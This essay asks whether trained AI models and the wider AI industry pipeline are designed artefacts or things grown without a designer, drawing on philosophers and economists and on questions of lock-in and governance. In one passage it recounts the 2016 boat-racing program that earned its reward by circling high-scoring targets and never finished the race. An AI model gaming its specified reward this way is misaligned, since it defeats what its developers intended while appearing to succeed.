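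The missile talks began in 1981, broke down for more than a year and took six years in all. Negotiators could take that long because missiles changed little during the talks. An AI treaty that took as long would have to cover models that nobody could describe when the talks started, so negotiators would probably need a temporary limit on training first.

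## Where the comparison with designed artefacts breaks down

Typewriters, reactors and missiles have designers. Someone who wants a different typewriter can ask the manufacturer for one, and a government can tell its missile builders to stop. The same view of AI, as something its makers designed and could redesign, fits a single product fairly well but fits a chain of chip factories, data centres, labs, lenders and customers less well.

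### What makes something an artefact

Philosophers usually define an artefact as an object that someone has intentionally made for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* divides this definition into three conditions. Someone must make the object intentionally, which excludes the shavings a woodcarver leaves on the floor. They must alter some material, which excludes a stick you throw for a dog. They must also have a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when someone idly tears up a sheet of paper. The philosopher Risto Hilpinen defines an artefact more briefly as an object with an author, whose intention explains what sort of thing it is.

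Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that people can make a cup only if they have a reasonably full idea of what a cup is and largely succeed in giving the clay the features they have in mind. A potter whose cup leaks has still made a cup, though a bad one, but a potter who accidentally flings wet clay over the walls has not. So makers can't be completely wrong about the nature of what they make, whereas everyone could be completely wrong about the nature of gold.

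Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, add that an artefact has both a physical structure, which a physicist could describe without mentioning what the object is for, and a function, which depends on people's intentions. We can say that the object works well or badly only in relation to its function.

A mechanical clock fits this account well. The hour hand has to turn once for every twelve turns of the minute hand, so the clockmaker might use one pair of wheels to slow the motion by a factor of three and another to slow it by a factor of four. The clock's purpose explains how many teeth each wheel has. If the clock loses ten minutes a day, it is faulty, even though it obeys the laws of physics.

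Most cities fit less well, because someone designed each house, street and sewer but usually nobody designed the whole. Thomasson, following Hilpinen, says a village that grew this way is strictly not an artefact, although people made every part of it. Some cities are exceptions, such as Brasília, which Brazil's government built to a plan in the late 1950s.

A natural language hardly fits the comparison with designed artefacts. English grammar helps people understand each other, but nobody chose it for that purpose, and children learn to follow rules that few adults could state.

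The boundary between artefacts and by-products is blurred. A garden path is an artefact if someone laid it out, but a by-product if people kept walking the same way to the vegetable patch, even if the two look identical. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concluded from cases like this that "artefact" is not a useful theoretical term. But it can still be useful to know whether someone planned a thing, because that person may be able to change the plan.

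### Is a model grown or made?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". Developers create the right conditions and put a scaffold in the ground, he says, and what grows on it is more complex than anything they could have designed.

Engineers choose the data, the rewards and the size of the network, but the training software sets the weights, and no engineer decides what a particular weight is for. A clockmaker can explain why a wheel has 40 teeth, but a lab has to test a finished model to find out what it can do. This is why, in August 2026, OpenAI could say only that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

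Clark's favourite example is a boat in a video game. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to race the boat by rewarding it for a high score. The program learned to drive in circles through the same high-scoring target, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. It was good at earning the reward its developers had specified, but nobody had intended the behaviour.

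Clark's speech also drew a political attack from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who accused him of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark was sincere. Clark's motives don't affect whether his description is right, and others had used it before him. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the Center for Humane Technology, which in 2024 called AI systems more "grown" or "trained" than programmed.

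People can grow something and still have made it. Farmers grow seedless grapes, which Sperber counts as biological artefacts. Pleasing people also helps the plant spread, because growers propagate the vines they like. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Szymanski's *What Is the Terroir of Synthetic Yeast?* describes wine, bread and beer as the results of a long collaboration between people and yeast. A brewer still makes beer on purpose, and one who sells a bad barrel is at least partly responsible for it.

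Perhaps "grown" and "made" seem like opposites only because people rely too much on examples like clocks. *Artefact Kinds Need Not Be Kinds of Artefacts* criticises philosophers for drawing their examples from lifeless physical objects and neglecting biological and social ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether parts of a model that nobody planned have functions. In 2024 Hurshman argued that engineers' intentions don't give these parts functions, because engineers have no beliefs about what the parts do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) responds with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater, helped by minerals that form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. On this view, resisting cracks is the minerals' function because it helps the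 concrete do what the Romans wanted, and a part of a neural network likewise has a function if it contributes to what people use the model for.

The reply works for abilities that people want, but not for an ability that nobody wanted, such as breaking into other companies' computers, which serves no purpose the lab had in mind. Calling the model an artefact identifies who is responsible for such an ability, but doesn't explain how to remove it.

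Crops and yeast also differ from models in what makes them change. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change within themselves, while artefacts depend on something outside them. On this basis, *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (Fourie, 2025) classes AI systems as artefacts, because people impose the systems' ends through design, training and use. A vine keeps growing in an abandoned vineyard, but a model does nothing once someone switches off the computer. Fourie adds that training, users' requests and the system's surroundings can combine by chance to produce behaviour that nobody intended.

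A trained model is therefore an artefact, but its makers know much less about it than Thomasson expects makers to know about what they make. Leaders who want a different model can't remove abilities one at a time, as a clockmaker removes a wheel. They have to change the training conditions and see what model results, as Moonshot did when it tried to limit its model's hacking skills.

### The lab and the industry

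Fourie describes AI as a series of layers, each of which is the raw material for the next: hardware, data centres, models, and the services that people buy. Different people can impose different purposes at each layer, and these may conflict. So a conclusion about a model doesn't necessarily apply to the whole pipeline.

A lab's own pipeline is largely designed. Managers decide which jobs run on which chips, what a model must pass before release and who may use it, and they can usually say why. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1964), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, called such an arrangement an organisation, which he defined as an order that someone creates by putting the parts in their places according to a plan. OpenAI's leaders decided in September 2026 to stop training their most capable models, and the training stopped.

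Some lab practices develop without a plan, like the unplanned garden path. Suppose a few engineers start asking a model to review their code because their colleagues are busy. Others copy them, and a year later nobody remembers how to manage without it. If managers then write this into the lab's rules, they are formalising a habit that already exists. Koslicki (2018), in *Artifacts*, objects that theories such as Thomasson's exaggerate what human intentions can do, and the objection seems fair for cases like this. But once managers notice the habit, they have the authority to change it.

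Nobody has a designer's authority over the industry-wide pipeline. TSMC planned its factories, Nvidia its chips, Anthropic its models and the banks their loans, each for its own reasons. Some of the people who mattered most, such as the engineers who developed graphics chips for video games, didn't know they were helping to make deep learning possible.

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson described this kind of outcome in his eighteenth-century work *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*. He wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The first person to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not realise he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson warned readers not to credit the legendary founders of Rome and Sparta with plans that nobody could have made.

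Hayek used a shortened version of Ferguson's phrase as the title of an essay in 1967. He thought that people since the ancient Greeks had divided things too neatly into the natural and the man-made, and so had no place for language, money or markets. He called these spontaneous orders, which form when many people respond to their own circumstances while following some of the same rules. Similarly, we can predict the overall pattern of iron filings around a magnet, but not where each filing will end up.

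The tomato harvester shows how designed technologies can together produce a result that nobody designed. Researchers at the University of California built a machine that picks tomatoes in a single pass, and others bred a tougher, less tasty tomato to withstand it. The machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Two researchers who studied the case found that neither the machine's developers nor the tomato's breeders had wanted to concentrate the industry.

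AI is more concentrated than most of the orders Hayek had in mind, such as languages, which can have millions of speakers. A handful of companies make nearly all the processors and fast memory for AI, and the leaders of six of the most important companies signed the White House accord in one room. Nobody planned the industry as a whole, but a small group could plan much more of it than they do now.

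### Does a thing without a designer answer to anyone?

It is tempting to go straight from the lack of a designer to the strong claim. The argument would run like this:

1. Artefacts answer to their designers, who can change them or stop making them.
2. Nobody designed the industry-wide pipeline.
3. So the industry-wide pipeline answers to nobody.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Tenants answer to their landlords and a homeowner has no landlord, but the homeowner still answers to the tax office. The argument needs the stronger premise that a thing can answer only to its designers.

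That premise is false, because people can govern things that nobody designed. Arthur's imaginary islanders came to drive on the same side of the road without a plan, and afterwards no driver could safely switch alone. Swedish drivers couldn't safely switch alone either, but on 3 September 1967 the government moved all traffic from the left to the right. In a referendum twelve years earlier, 83% of voters had rejected the change. Swedish drivers therefore fit the middle claim about AI labs but not the strong one.

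Hayek himself thought that people could shape a spontaneous order, mainly through law. He compared this to growing a crystal. A chemist can't place each molecule, but can create the conditions in which a crystal will form. He also recognised that some rules need enforcement, because each person benefits when others obey them but would gain by breaking them. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma faces the same incentives.

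But he required the rules to be general, because officials don't know enough about each person's circumstances to improve matters by giving individual orders. By this standard, a law that made every frontier lab wait 60 days would be acceptable, but the Commerce Department's letter about two of Anthropic's models would not. This is a good argument against officials who want to set the price of bread, but it is weaker for an industry with a handful of leading labs, because inspectors could visit each one and learn most of what they needed to know.

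Designers also often lack control over the artefacts they have made. Winner describes about 200 low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over the parkways of Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for twelve-foot buses. Following a biography, Winner says Moses wanted to keep poor and black people, who mostly travelled by bus, away from the parkways and a popular beach. Historians have since disputed this motive, but the buses couldn't fit whatever Moses intended, and they still wouldn't have fitted if he had changed his mind after the bridges opened.

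Software can get out of its maker's control much faster. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread between computers far more quickly than he had expected. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the program had clogged the network. A lab that publishes a model's weights and then regrets it is in a similar position.

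The lack of a designer also makes changing the pipeline slower and harder to organise, though not impossible. The owner of a dangerous clock can complain to its maker, but nobody is at present responsible for the whole AI pipeline. TSMC can say that it only makes chips, the banks that they only lend money, and each lab that its rivals would carry on without it. They may all be right about their own part. Some government or group of companies would have to take on responsibility for the whole pipeline before anyone could redirect it.

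### What lasts and what gets replaced

The history of keyboards and reactors suggests that an early choice can bind an industry for generations. The QWERTY layout is about 150 years old. American regulators first licensed nuclear plants for 40 years and have since allowed many to run for 60. Nothing at the AI frontier is that old, and much of it will be out of use in a few years.

The table gives rough lifetimes for the main parts of the AI pipeline, and what else people could do with each.

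| Part | How long it lasts | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| A model's popularity | Weeks or months | Developers can train it further or distill it |
| AI chips | A few years | Other models that need similar arithmetic |
| Compute contracts | From 90 days' notice to commitments through 2045 | Any work that the capacity suits |
| Debt | Years or decades | None, but the borrower can repay it from any income |
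| Chip factories | Decades, with new machinery | Phones, cars and other electronics |
| Power stations and grids | Decades | Anything that runs on electricity |
| Published weights | Indefinitely | Anyone with enough chips can retrain them |
| Laws, companies and professional habits | Years to generations | Lawmakers, owners and staff can revise them |

Rapid replacement gives a lab frequent chances to change course, especially while it is growing. If a lab doubles its stock of chips every year, the chips it owns today will be at most an eighth of the total in three years, so it can move to a different kind by changing what it buys. If it instead stops growing and replaces a fifth of today's chips each year, it will still be running 40% of them in three years. Slowing down therefore makes it harder for leaders to change hardware, even if they want to do both.

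However, a pattern can outlast its parts if people choose each new part to fit the rest. Individual typewriters also wore out within years, but typists' habits kept the keyboard layout in use. Hayek made the same point about the division of labour, which people renew every day through their work and trade.

Whether a pipeline remains the same after its parts are replaced depends on the test used. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a theory in which two artefacts made of different materials can count as the same if they have the same function and work in the same way. By that test, a lab could replace every chip, model and contract within ten years and still have the same pipeline. The philosopher Beth Preston argues that a society reproduces people's intentions along with its objects. For example, people intend to make plates because they grew up with plates.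 Researchers who have only worked on building larger and larger models may likewise find it hard to want anything else, so professional habits could be among the most durable parts of the pipeline. This is plausible, but AI research has changed direction before, and many of today's researchers trained in methods that labs have since abandoned.

A nuclear reactor commits its owner to one design because it is durable and specialised. A light-water reactor can't become a gas-cooled one, and it takes decades to pay for itself. In AI, most of the durable parts have other uses. TSMC could move production from AI chips back to phone chips if demand changed, and a power station can supply electricity for any purpose. The specialised parts mostly don't last. Published weights are an exception, but they don't commit anyone to training the next model.

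Debt is the main exception, because it can outlast the things it paid for. Suppose Larch, the invented lab, borrows $10 billion for chips that will earn money for five years, and repays $1 billion a year for ten years, ignoring interest. After five years it still owes $5 billion, and the chips earn nothing. Unless it has saved enough, it has to buy new chips to earn the money it owes on the old ones. The owner of a reactor with a 20-year loan and a 40-year licence doesn't have this problem. Lenders try to avoid the problem by asking for repayment while the equipment still has some value, so Larch might not find anyone willing to lend on such terms, but if it did, the short life of its chips would make it harder to stop.
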